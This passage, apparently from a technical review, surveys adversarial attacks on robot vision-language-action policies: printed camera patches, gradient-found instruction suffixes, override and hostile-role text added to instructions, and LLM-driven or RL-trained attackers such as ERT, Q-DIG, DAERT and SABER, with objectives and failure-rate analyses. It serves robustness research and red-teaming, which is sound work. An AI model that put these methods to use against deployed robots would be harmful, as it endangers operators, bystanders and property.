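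With queries alone, the patches reached an average "attack success rate" of 86.0% for OpenVLA on LIBERO, ranging from 68% on Goal to 100% on Spatial. Patches built from real-robot photographs reached 79.3%. Han and colleagues report a rate of 23.5% with no patch, so the measure is evidently the rate of task failure and doesn't show how often the robot performed the action the attacker chose. They also placed printed patches in view of a fixed camera above a real Franka arm's workspace, and describe the induced behaviour as controllable and repeatable.

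### How much a harmless patch does

Any foreign object in the camera image can disturb a policy trained only on uncluttered demonstrations. Three of the studies tested a patch that was not designed as an attack. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used random noise, and Han and colleagues used an ordinary picture. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with all patches pasted into simulated images.

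| Study and victim | No patch | Harmless patch | Optimised patch | Difference between the two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, UADA on OpenVLA | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% | 71.7 points |
| Xu and colleagues, EDPA on OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 53.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues, EDPA on OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 50.5 points |
| Xu and colleagues, EDPA on π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 26.7 points |
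| Han and colleagues, DURA with queries only, on OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% | 46.5 points |

The optimised pattern clearly matters in every row, but the effect of a harmless patch on OpenVLA varies from about 5 to 21 points. Wang and colleagues used noise patches of about the same size as those of Xu and colleagues, so their results probably differ because of where the patches were placed. Wang and colleagues chose places that kept the objects visible, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover something important.

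The control also matters when comparing attacks. Han and colleagues compared DURA with a simpler query-based attack that they adapted from TMA. The simpler attack scored 42.3%, only 2.8 percentage points above the 39.5% for their harmless picture.

### Seeing only the start of a run

The patches so far came from recordings of complete runs, but an attacker may see only the start of a job. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) studies this case. This team, led by Xiaofei Wang, is different from the earlier one with matching surnames. The attacker records the first 10 to 40 frames, builds one patch from them, and leaves it in view for the rest of the run.

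The method places the patch on the area of the last recorded frame that receives the most attention when the model processes the words of the instruction. It then optimises the pattern to shift the attention that belongs to the nouns, so that "bowl" no longer directs the model to the bowl, and to make the arm's path bend sharply. To bend the path, it generates 100 possible directions of movement and trains the patch to steer the arm in the direction that would bend it most. The attacker needs the model's internal attention and gradients, which Xiaofei Wang and colleagues call "gray-box" access.

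Patches built from 30 frames made OpenVLA fail in an average of 81.0% of simulated rollouts, with 1,000 rollouts per suite. With 10 frames the average was 58.7%, ranging from 33.4% on Spatial to 83.2% on Object. The older UADA objective averaged 58.9% with the same 30 frames. That result doesn't isolate the effect of limiting UADA to part of the run, because Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also used far fewer optimisation steps than UADA's inventors had.

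Xiaofei Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of rollouts that fail under attack, and report 12.0% for UADA on Long with 10 frames. That figure is hard to reconcile with their definition, because OpenVLA fails nearly half of its Long rollouts without a patch, according to both the 2024 study and Xu and colleagues. Perhaps Xiaofei Wang and colleagues counted only rollouts that succeed without the patch, in which case their rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

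Theirs is the clearest real-robot test of a printed patch in this section. They mounted an 18 by 18 centimetre print on a rigid support, facing the overhead camera of a ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. Success in putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success in moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%. These drops are far too large to be chance. However, there were no trials with a blank board or an ordinary picture of the same size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of the board.

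Building a patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, but a robot typically gets through 30 frames in a few seconds. Unless the robot pauses, an attacker would have to film the start of one run and use the patch in a later run of the same job, which is realistic if the robot repeats its work all day.

### Solid objects, chosen targets and written reasoning

A flat patch looks narrower as the camera moves to the side. At 60 degrees from head-on it appears half as wide, and from the edge it disappears. This matters for a wrist camera, whose view of the table changes throughout the task. A solid object stays visible from every side, but each side shows a different part of its surface, so the attacker has to find a texture that works from all of them. Attackers can use expectation over transformation for this if the software renders the object from random camera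 positions instead of skewing a flat picture.

Two attacks from 2026 use solid objects. One, from March, optimises an object to have a consistent effect across viewpoints. The other, from September, uses a textured sphere 3 centimetres across. Viewed face-on, the sphere has about one forty-sixth the area of the 18-centimetre print, and it could easily pass for a marble or a toy left on the table. Its small size also leaves few pixels for the pattern, and earlier results suggest that this limits the attack. Wang and colleagues found that TMA caused more failures as they enlarged the patch from 3% to 10% of the image.

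In OAPA, an attack from November 2026, the position of the patch determines which object the robot can no longer handle properly. The attacker can therefore choose the target object after seeing the table, without optimising a new pattern. This gives the attacker more control than UADA or EDPA does, but the robot still only fails at its task and does not complete a different one.

TRAP, which Huang and colleagues published in 2026, targets policies that write out their reasoning before they move. A patch in the camera's view can change what the policy writes about the task, and the policy then acts on the false text. Trinh and colleagues instead altered the text inside the software. Han and colleagues group TRAP with EDPA and UPA-RFAS as attacks built on accessible models or shared representations, which may work less well on models with a different architecture.

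### The threat model these attacks share

In all of these attacks, the attacker puts something in view of the camera and then leaves it alone. They cannot edit the instruction, the model's weights or the motor commands. For EDPA and the partial-trajectory attack, they still need to know the instruction in advance, because its words are used to compute the patch. DURA optimises one patch over many scenes and instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the exact task.

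Unlike a text edit, a patch remains after an operator retypes the instruction. To stop the attack, someone has to notice the patch and remove or cover it. Even then, the robot may have to continue from a scene changed by its earlier mistakes.

On the other hand, the attacker can't respond to anything that happens once the robot starts. If someone turns the camera or sets a box in front of the patch, the attack may end. Expectation over transformation partly makes up for this by preparing the pattern for many situations in advance, but it covers only the variation that the attacker thought to include. Most of these patches are also optimised on recorded images in which the robot moves correctly. Only patches optimised on complete rollouts account for the unusual scenes that the patch itself causes.

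## Adversarial instructions found by gradient search and by language models

A gradient method can make each pixel of a patch slightly lighter or darker, but changing an instruction means replacing whole tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Some researchers use the victim model's gradients to choose which tokens to try. Others have a language model write complete instructions, then run the robot on them to find out which ones make it fail.

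### A suffix that selects an action

*Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, June 2025) used gradients to find adversarial instructions. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first text attack of its kind on VLA models. The attack adapts greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make chatbots answer requests they normally refuse. GCG searches for a string of tokens, called the suffix, to add to the end of a prompt. The chatbot version looks for a suffix that makes the opening words of a compliant answer likely, while the VLA version looks for one that makes a chosen low-level action likely, such as moving the gripper to the left.

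OpenVLA suits this method because its actions are tokens too. If u₁ to u₇ are the tokens of the action the attacker wants, the search tries to minimise

L(δ) = −Σᵢ log p(uᵢ | o, ℓ ⊕ δ, u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where o is the camera image and ℓ ⊕ δ is the instruction with the suffix δ. The loss is zero when the model is certain to output the chosen action.

The search starts with an arbitrary suffix. For each position j, backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to eⱼ, the vector that represents the token now in that position. Replacing that token with another, whose vector is e′, should change the loss by about

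ΔL ≈ (e′ − eⱼ) · ∇L

This estimate takes little compute but is rough, because it assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two tokens. The search therefore uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process from there.

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. OpenVLA's language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a ten-token suffix allows about 320,000 single-token replacements in every round. One backward pass estimates how each would change the loss. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to guess replacements and query the model about each one. According to Yan and colleagues, Jones and colleagues also extended the attack to black-box victims by building suffixes on one model and transferring them to another. A flow-matching model such as π0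 has no action tokens whose probability the search could raise, so the attacker would need a different loss and would have to compute gradients through the decoder's steps.

The attacker adds the suffix once, before the rollout starts, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues note that the effect can persist as the camera images change. The loss above doesn't guarantee this. If the search used only the first image, the suffix will keep working only as long as the text influences the model's actions more than the changes in the image do. Averaging the loss over many recorded images optimizes for persistence directly, but takes more computation.

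Even a suffix whose effect persisted perfectly would not redirect the task. An arm that keeps moving left will miss the bowl, but it won't pick the bowl up and put it somewhere else. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes the behavior Jones and colleagues induced as "specific incorrect actions".

*FreezeVLA* (2025) uses gradient-optimised text to strengthen an attack on the image. The attacker wants an image that makes the robot stop moving whatever the instruction is. The method first optimises a set of prompts to make freezing as unlikely as possible. It then alters the image until the model tends to freeze even with those prompts, in the hope that it will freeze more readily with ordinary instructions.

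### Readable edits and random strings in VLA-Fool

A GCG suffix usually looks like gibberish, so an operator reading the instruction would probably notice it. VLA-Fool, a set of attacks by Yan and colleagues, includes a version of GCG that keeps the instruction grammatical. It finds the token where the gradient is largest and replaces it with another of the same part of speech. Some of the candidate replacements are chosen to cause one of four kinds of confusion, such as vague references or negation. Yan and colleagues also tested three simple additions to the instruction that require no access to the model.

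The attacks targeted a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, and success was measured as the share of rollouts that failed the original task. The table shows averages across the four suites. Two of these averages differ by one to three points from those Yan and colleagues printed.

| Change to the instruction | Access | Average failure rate | Does it still describe the same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
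| Ordinary GCG | White-box | 79.2% | Nothing in the method requires it |
| Vague references, such as "the object" | White-box | 74.1% | Only if the scene makes the reference clear |
| Changed or missing colours, sizes and materials | White-box | 56.4% | Often not |
| Blurred positions and quantities | White-box | 42.6% | Roughly |
| Negations and altered comparisons | White-box | 50.9% | Usually not |
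| Added text that overrides the instruction | Black-box | 71.4% | No |
| Added string of random code | Black-box | 82.3% | The original wording remains |
| Hostile role placed before the instruction | Black-box | 40.5% | No |

The random code required neither optimisation nor access to the model, yet it caused slightly more failures than GCG. The difference is within sampling error, but these results don't show any benefit from the gradient. GCG's particular strength is aiming for a chosen action, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

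Some of the failures may be correct responses to the altered instruction. If an edit changes "red" to "blue", a robot that picks up the blue object has done what it was told. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the original task was to open the middle drawer, but the altered instruction referred to that drawer in the negative. The robot moved about at random and opened nothing. Yan and colleagues treat this as a breakdown in the model's understanding. The random movements do suggest that, but leaving the drawer shut may have been correct.

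Yan and colleagues used only a program, Sentence-BERT, to check whether the edited instructions kept their meaning. It scores how similar two sentences are. They ran it on the edits for the Spatial suite and found that failures became more common as similarity fell. One would also expect this pattern if the less similar instructions increasingly described a different task.

The number of rollouts was small. Five trials on each of ten tasks should give 50 per suite, but the reported percentages fit 42 each on Spatial and Goal, 30 on Object and 24 on Long. Yan and colleagues may have left out rollouts that fail without an attack, but their main results don't include a failure rate for the unaltered instructions. If they kept such rollouts, the lower failure rates are weak evidence that the attacks caused the failures. For example, blurring positions and quantities in the instructions led to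 failure in 50% of Long rollouts, but in Wang and colleagues' patch study OpenVLA failed in 46.3% of Long rollouts with no attack.

VLA-Fool also changes both inputs together to alter the match between image regions and words as much as possible. Average failure rates under this attack range from 95.6% to 100%. The results pair each suite only with the other three, which suggests that Yan and colleagues combined scenes from one suite with instructions from another. If so, some tasks may have been impossible.

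### Accepting a harmful request and failing a harmless one

Papers on robots use the word "jailbreak" for attacks with two different goals. BadRobot and RoboPAIR, which Liu and colleagues include in their survey, test whether an attacker can get a robot's chat-model planner to accept a harmful request. These attacks succeed if the robot does what the attacker asks. The attacks in VLA-Fool are meant to make a policy fail at a harmless task, so they succeed if the robot doesn't do what its instruction says.

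Attacks on VLA models mostly don't have to overcome refusals, because the models' training data pair instructions with movements and the models usually output only movements. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) asked a vision-language model for instructions that would make objects fall off a table. 3D-Diffuser, a smaller policy that also turns images and text into arm movements, carried out some of them. The researchers recommend training robots to refuse such instructions, as developers already do with chatbots.

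An attacker who can type freely into a VLA model therefore has little need for clever wording to request something dangerous. Such wording is more useful when someone else will read the instruction. Karnik and colleagues found that 3D-Diffuser also knocked objects off the table when told to move them gently or leave them alone. They point out that a malicious user could exploit this with a sentence that engineers would have no reason to block.

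### Embodied Red Teaming

Karnik and colleagues' main interest was in ordinary requests. Their method, Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), searches for instructions that a person might plausibly give and that the robot nevertheless fails to carry out. It tries to minimise

Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

where R is the robot's success on instruction cᵢ and Div measures how much the N instructions differ from one another. Every instruction must also be feasible, meaning that it describes something the robot has learned to do and can do in the scene.

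GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short label for the task, and writes five lists of instructions that should be difficult to understand. A program keeps the most varied list. The robot attempts every instruction on it, and the ones it fails go into the next prompt as examples to imitate. The search needs no gradients because it uses only a record of which attempts succeeded.

Karnik and colleagues tested 3D-Diffuser on two simulated benchmarks, CALVIN (27 tasks) and RLBench (18 tasks). With instructions refined through a search for failures, its success rate fell from about 90% to 53% on CALVIN and from 79% to 3% on RLBench. When GPT-4o only rephrased CALVIN's own instructions, success was 66.9%, so a large part of the drop on CALVIN occurred without any search. GR-1, a different policy, also did worse on the refined instructions, even though the search had used only 3D-Diffuser's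 results.

In a narrower test on a VLA model, OpenVLA had to pick up a Coke can from 25 starting arrangements in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot scenes. It succeeded in 76.0% of attempts with the benchmark's single instruction and in 30.8% with ERT's. For both this test and the RLBench one, GPT-4o wrote ERT's instructions without any feedback from the robot, because the first batch already caused so many failures. These two results show how badly the policies handled a chatbot's ordinary wording. Only the CALVIN experiment tested the search loop, and there additional rounds of feedback lowered success further.

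Karnik and colleagues relied on the prompt to keep the instructions feasible, and no person or separate program systematically checked whether the instructions still described the task. They judged the examples they printed to be accurate, and most are. For instance, "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" does describe opening a drawer, though the robot never succeeded with it. But one of the eleven worst instructions, listed under a task called "push into drawer", asks the robot only to open the drawer. This may be a labelling mistake, because the paper's discussion assigns the same sentence to the drawer-opening task.

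The training data are a likely cause of such failures. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues audited several widely used collections and found little variety in their instructions. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues add that visual input can overwhelm the few words in an instruction, so that the policy learns particular phrasings instead of their meaning. If a policy has only ever received "open the drawer", its training has not taught it what "grip the handle gently" adds.

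### Q-DIG's archive of wordings

ERT can keep finding the same kind of failure because it models each round on the last round's successes. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) presents Q-DIG, which requires variety. Q-DIG is based on quality-diversity search, a form of evolutionary search that collects the best solution of each kind instead of a single best one overall.

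Q-DIG's archive has eight places, one for each style of wording. Five styles, including step-by-step instructions, rare words and unnecessary adverbs, come from the failures that Karnik and colleagues described. Srikanth and colleagues added three more, including slang. In each round, the program takes an instruction from the archive and a target style, and GPT-4o rewrites the instruction in that style, using the first camera image as context. This mutation step produces five sets of ten candidates, and the program keeps the most varied set.

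The robot attempts each new instruction several times, and a language model acting as judge decides which style the instruction actually has. The instruction enters the archive if the place for that style is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. The score is

J(c) = p(1 − p)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An instruction that works half the time scores 0.25, the maximum. One that works 10% of the time scores 0.09, and one that never works scores zero, as does one that always works. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score to avoid contrived sentences that no robot could be expected to follow. The choice makes sense for finding weak spots to repair, but a saboteur would prefer the instructions that never work.

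The main experiments used the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite, where the policy cannot infer the task from the picture. The table gives each policy's success rate before retraining on Q-DIG's instructions. Except for the original instructions, each rate is based on two instructions per task, with 50 attempts per instruction.

| Policy | Original instructions | GPT-4o rephrasings | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
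| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

Q-DIG's instructions were clearly more harmful than plain rephrasings for two of the policies, but they were not more harmful than ERT's overall. For GR00T N1.6, even the plain rephrasings were more harmful than Q-DIG's instructions. This fits the scoring rule, which discards instructions on which the policy always fails.

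Q-DIG's advantage is coverage. Its instructions filled 97.2% of the archive on LIBERO, compared with 32.5% for ERT and 36.3% for rephrasing. The comparison favours Q-DIG because only Q-DIG targeted the eight styles, and the same kind of language-model judge both guided its search and sorted the results. Rephrasing scored slightly higher than Q-DIG on LIBERO on a measure of how much the wording varies within a set, but Q-DIG did better on a measure based on sentence embeddings, which reflects meaning more than wording.

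Srikanth and colleagues also ran a study with 40 people, who saw pictures of a scene before and after a task and ranked three instructions by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's instructions had the best average rank at 1.67, followed by rephrasing at 2.10 and ERT at 2.24. When participants instead rated each instruction on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG still beat ERT, but its lead over rephrasing was not statistically significant. The study did not ask participants whether each instruction matched the finished task, although the pictures would have let them judge this, so an instruction that sounded natural could still have described the wrong task.

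The scoring rule gives some indirect evidence that Q-DIG's instructions kept their meaning, because every instruction that scored above zero led to the right result at least once. This is fairly reassuring on the Goal suite, although a policy that ignored an unfamiliar sentence and did a default task instead could occasionally succeed by luck.

Srikanth and colleagues used Q-DIG to find instructions in a simulated copy of a scene, then gave them to a real Kinova arm, controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, that had to push a Coke can. With the original wording, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. With four Q-DIG wordings, it succeeded in 0, 8, 5 and 10 attempts out of 10, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 in simulation. With so few attempts, only the wording that never worked is clearly worse than the original. However, the wordings rank in nearly the same order in both settings, which suggests that a simulator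 can help identify wordings that will cause failures on a real arm.

### DAERT and mode collapse

ERT and Q-DIG use GPT-4o as it is and change only its prompts. DAERT, which Tong, He and colleagues (2026) present in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker that writes the instructions. The attacker rewords an instruction, the robot attempts the task in a simulator, and the attacker earns a reward if the robot fails. Standard reinforcement learning would maximise the expected reward,

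J = Σ P(ℓ′) R(ℓ′)

where P(ℓ′) is the probability that the attacker writes the instruction ℓ′, R(ℓ′) is its reward, and the sum covers all possible instructions.

Suppose that 1,000 different rewordings all defeat the robot and each earn a reward of 1. An attacker that always writes the same one has the same expected reward as an attacker that uses all 1,000 equally often, so the objective does not favour variety. Training tends to reduce variety, because it can reinforce only the sentences that the attacker happens to write. Those sentences become more likely to be written and reinforced again, while the others become rarer. The result is mode collapse, in which the attacker repeats a few tricks and a tester learns little about the robot's other weaknesses.

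Tong and colleagues say that DAERT avoids this by "evaluating a uniform policy", meaning an imaginary writer that picks every next word at random. Failure First's unofficial summary of the same title identifies the method as ROVER, from *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which tested it on mathematics problems. In its basic form, the value of adding the word a to an unfinished text s is

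Q(s, a) = (1/|V|) Σ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the text after adding a, V is the vocabulary, and the sum covers every possible next word a′. For the last word, Q is the reward. If the reward is 1 for a robot failure and 0 otherwise, Q(s, a) is the chance that a random continuation will end in a failure.

Suppose an instruction can begin with "retrieve" or "lift", and each word has four possible continuations. Three of the continuations after "retrieve" make the robot fail, but only one after "lift" does, so the words have values of 0.75 and 0.25. An attacker trained only for reward could get a reward of 1 with either word and might settle on a single sentence. With ROVER, the attacker is more likely to choose words with higher values, so it favours openings that lead to many different failures. In this example, it uses "retrieve" more often but still uses "lift".

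The theory behind ROVER assumes that each sentence always earns the same reward, either 0 or 1. This holds for a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, but not for π0, whose random noise can make the same instruction succeed once and fail the next time. Only experiments can therefore show whether DAERT finds diverse instructions. Tong and colleagues report that it found a wider range of effective instructions than other methods.

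They also report that DAERT reduced average task success from 93.33% to 5.85% in a study that attacked both π0 and OpenVLA, but these figures appear to describe π0 alone. Failure First gives the same numbers for π0 on LIBERO and reports a separate fall from 76.50% to 6.25% for OpenVLA. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also measured 76.5% for OpenVLA without an attack. With OpenVLA at that rate, the two models could average 93.33% only if π0 succeeded 110% of the time. Weighting the models equally, average success would fall from 84.9% to about 6.1%.

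Ordinary paraphrases did far less damage in Li, Tan and colleagues' tests. But DAERT's instructions differ from ordinary paraphrases in length and content as well as in how the attacker found them. In one of several examples in Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, a short instruction to put milk in a basket grows to 29 words, with added requirements to orient the carton correctly and not to disturb other objects. A fair control would add similar detail without searching for failures. Promptfoo also notes that no independent reproduction is documented.

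Failure First describes three automatic checks on DAERT's instructions. One rejects malformed text, one uses a language model to compare the new sentence with the original and requires a similarity score of at least 0.6, and one limits the length to 50 words. The milk example shows that an instruction can pass these checks even though it changes the task, since putting the carton in the basket without disturbing anything is stricter than putting it in the basket. A robot that leaves the carton on the floor has failed at both tasks, but because the request changed, the failure can't be attributed to rephrasing alone.

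The average damage also depends on which models are attacked. According to Failure First, Tong and colleagues excluded π0.5 because it completed tasks even when told to take no action. Leaving out a policy that responds little to instructions makes the average look greater than it would be across all available models. But the reason for excluding π0.5 may not hold for all tasks. On the Goal suite, π0.5 never succeeded with a wrong instruction in Li, Tan and colleagues' tests, and the ERT and Q-DIG wordings lowered its success rate by about 30 points.

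Failure First also reports that instructions built against π0 worked on OpenVLA in SimplerEnv and on 3D-Diffuser in CALVIN without further training.

### Whether these searches are agentic

All these attacks are single-shot. Whether they are also agentic depends on how the search makes its choices.

GCG repeats a fixed calculation. ERT also repeats one kind of step, but it uses feedback. GPT-4o writes a list of instructions, the robot tries them, and the failures go into the next prompt. The version that Karnik and colleagues used on OpenVLA had no feedback, so it amounts to asking a language model for difficult phrasings.

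Q-DIG is closer to being an agentic attack because it has eight kinds of edit and an archive that carries results from one round to the next. But a fixed routine selects the stored instruction and the target style, and GPT-4o only does the rewriting. Someone who treats the whole program as the attacker could call it agentic, but no part of it analyzes why an edit failed and then chooses what kind to try next.

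DAERT's attacker learns from many rollouts during training. After training, it generates an instruction word by word, without choosing among tools or revising a draft in several steps. Unlike SABER, it therefore doesn't meet the definition of an agentic attack.

ERT, Q-DIG and DAERT need less access than GCG, but they need many rollouts. In the experiments, these ran in a simulator that automatically recorded whether each one succeeded. Srikanth and colleagues were limited to 3 to 12 rounds per search because each instruction required several rollouts. An attacker without a simulated copy of the scene would have to run them on a real robot or rely on transfer.

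## SABER, a trained language-model agent that edits robot instructions

SABER is an attack in which a language model with text-editing tools rewrites a robot's instruction over several turns. Wu and colleagues released it in March 2026 and list it as a paper for IROS, a major robotics conference. The attacker is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, fewer than half as many as OpenVLA. It does not use the weights or gradients of the model it attacks.

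### From the original instruction to the attacked rollout

Every attack needs two rollouts of the same task. In the clean rollout, the robot follows the original instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". The program records whether the robot succeeded, how many actions it took and how many constraint violations it caused.

The program then passes the instruction to the agent, which works in the ReAct format, alternating between writing down its reasoning and calling a tool. Each edit has two stages, called FIND and APPLY. For a word-level edit, FIND returns the instruction as a list of tokens. The agent picks one and chooses whether to replace it, remove it, add another or swap an attribute such as a colour. It might pick "bowl", and APPLY would then return "put the dish on the stove". The agent reads the new sentence and decides whether to edit it again. It can go through this sequence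 up to four times.

SABER edits instructions with three kinds of tools. Token tools change words or parts of words. Character tools imitate typing and scanning errors by inserting, deleting, replacing or transposing letters, or by changing their case. Clause tools, which Wu and colleagues call "prompt-level", insert a phrase or sentence. The inserted text might split the task into steps, express uncertainty, add a constraint or another objective, or ask the robot to verify something.

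When the agent has finished editing, the robot carries out the whole task with the final text, in what is called the attacked rollout. The robot doesn't move between edits, so the agent can't see that the robot still puts the bowl on the stove when the instruction says "dish", and then try another word. The robot's behaviour affects the agent only in training, through the reward the agent receives after the attacked rollout.

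### The reward and the training method

The reward compares the attacked rollout with the clean one:

R = R_O − λP

R_O measures how far the attack achieved its objective O. P is an optional penalty for conspicuous or resource-intensive editing, based on the agent's record of tool use, and λ sets its weight. Wu and colleagues train a separate agent for each of three objectives. One agent is rewarded when the robot fails the task, another when it needs more actions than in the clean rollout, and the third when it violates more constraints.

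The agents learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For one task and starting scene, the agent writes a group of G different edits, and the robot tries each of them. The method then gives edit i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

and makes the choices behind an edit more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that only one edit in a group of four makes the robot fail, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful edit gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Because the group's own average is the baseline, GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

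The method works badly if the agent rarely succeeds. When none of the four edits disturbs the robot, R_O is the same for each and only the penalties differ. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences, so training pushes the agent strongly towards the edit with the smallest penalty, even though that edit didn't affect the robot.

Wu and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training, which they call a cold start, and apply GRPO afterwards. In the cold start, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, uses the same tools on the same kind of tasks, and the Qwen model learns to imitate its records. An agent trained by GRPO alone lowered π0.5's success by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for an agent trained in both stages. They explain that without the cold start the agent drifts towards easy edits that don't work, which fits the weakness described above. The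 evidence is thin, though, because a gap of 8 points is only about five rollouts out of 60.

SABER trained only against π0.5, on the first seven tasks of each LIBERO suite (28 in all), with eight episodes per task. The tests used the remaining three tasks of each suite, with five episodes per task, on π0.5 and five models the agent had never attacked: π0, GR00T N1.5, X-VLA, InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA. The 12 test tasks were new to the agent but not very different from its training tasks, particularly in the Goal suite, where every task uses the same scene.

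### Results on six models

Average task success across the six models fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. Each model had 60 test episodes, so the 20.6-point fall amounts to 74 of 360 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the standard error would be a little under 3 points. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only 12 tasks, but chance alone can't plausibly explain the fall.

π0.5, the model the attack was trained on, lost 16.7 points, and the other five models lost 21.3 on average. That difference is within the sampling error, so it doesn't show that the attack became stronger when transferred. The losses across all six models suggest that the agent learned kinds of wording that many of these policies handle badly, rather than a peculiarity of π0.5.

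The agent trained to prolong the task raised the average number of actions from 184 to 282. The ratio of actions with the attack to actions without it, computed for each of the six models and then averaged, is 1.55. This mean would be 1.44 without GR00T N1.5, whose rollouts on the Spatial suite grew from 134 actions to 515.

An attack can lengthen the average rollout without slowing the robot, because a robot that fails usually keeps going until time runs out. If a task normally takes 100 actions and the limit is 500, the average doubles when a quarter of the attempts fail and the rest proceed as before. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the prolonged rollouts eventually succeeded, so it is unclear whether their agent found a way to slow the robot down or mostly another way to make it fail.

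The agent trained to cause constraint violations raised them from 618 to 823 per episode, a factor of 1.33. About half of the increase comes from the Goal suite, where violations rose by a factor of 2.59, and most of the rest comes from Long, where they rose by a factor of 1.39. They rose by a factor of 1.06 on Spatial and did not rise on Object. Counts this high imply several violations per action, so a longer rollout will accumulate more of them even if the robot is no clumsier. On Goal, the agent trained to prolong rollouts lengthened them by a factor of 2.56, almost the same as the increase in violations, but the two figures can't validly be divided because they come from different agents and different rollouts. A count of violations per action would show whether the robot became clumsier.

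Some edits reduced the violations. InternVLA-M1 had 476 violations per episode on Spatial with the original instructions and 130 with the edited ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an altered instruction can occasionally lead to safer or more efficient planning. Another possible explanation is that the robot did less.

### Why most of the failures are on Goal

The table gives the results for task failure by suite. Each row combines 15 episodes for each of the six models.

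| Suite | Success, original instruction | Success, edited instruction | Fall in points | Episodes lost out of 90 | Range of falls across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 | 8 | 6.7 to 13.3 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 8 | 0 to 20.0 |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% | 48.9 | 44 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 | 14 | 6.7 to 26.7 |

The Goal suite makes up a quarter of the test episodes but accounts for 44 of the 74 lost to the attack. Every model lost more episodes on Goal than on any other suite, so the pattern is much more convincing than the individual numbers.

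Those individual numbers are weak evidence because each model ran only 15 episodes per suite, so one episode is worth 6.7 points. On Spatial and Object, eight of the twelve falls amount to one lost episode or none, which ordinary variation can produce. When Li, Tan and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states with the same settings, 4% of the episodes ended differently. OpenVLA-OFT isn't supposed to use random numbers, so policies that do, such as π0.5, should vary more. Across all six models, the falls on Spatial and Object are a little over two standard errors, before allowing for each suite having only three test tasks.

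Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that the Goal and Long suites demand a lot of planning, while Spatial and Object demand a lot of perception and linking words to things. This explanation doesn't fit the data well. Goal has the shortest tasks, averaging 104 actions in the clean rollouts, and Long has the longest, averaging 355. If planning were the weak point, Long should have suffered most.

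A better explanation is how much the policy needs the text. In Li, Tan and colleagues' test with wrong instructions, π0.5 depended on the text most on Goal, followed by Object, Long and Spatial. SABER's edits lowered the same model's score by 46.7 points on Goal, 13.3 on Long, 6.7 on Spatial and 0 on Object. The two orders match except for Object. Perhaps an instruction naming the wrong object misleads the policy, while a clumsy sentence that still contains the right noun does not.

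A large enough change to an instruction's wording lowers success even where the picture shows much of the task, so text attacks may not be limited to cases where the text selects the task. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages. OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal fell from 97.9% to between 6.4% and 15.2%, depending on the language, and its success on Spatial fell from 97.6% to between 49.2% and 64.0%.

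The effect of changing an instruction depends as much on the policy under attack as on the suite. Li, Tan and colleagues measured twelve combinations of policy and suite, and found that paraphrases did damage only where the policy's success depended heavily on the instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, this was the case only on Goal. The original OpenVLA depends almost entirely on the instruction in every suite, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it, so the small effects they report for Spatial and Object come from newer policies that can rely on the picture.

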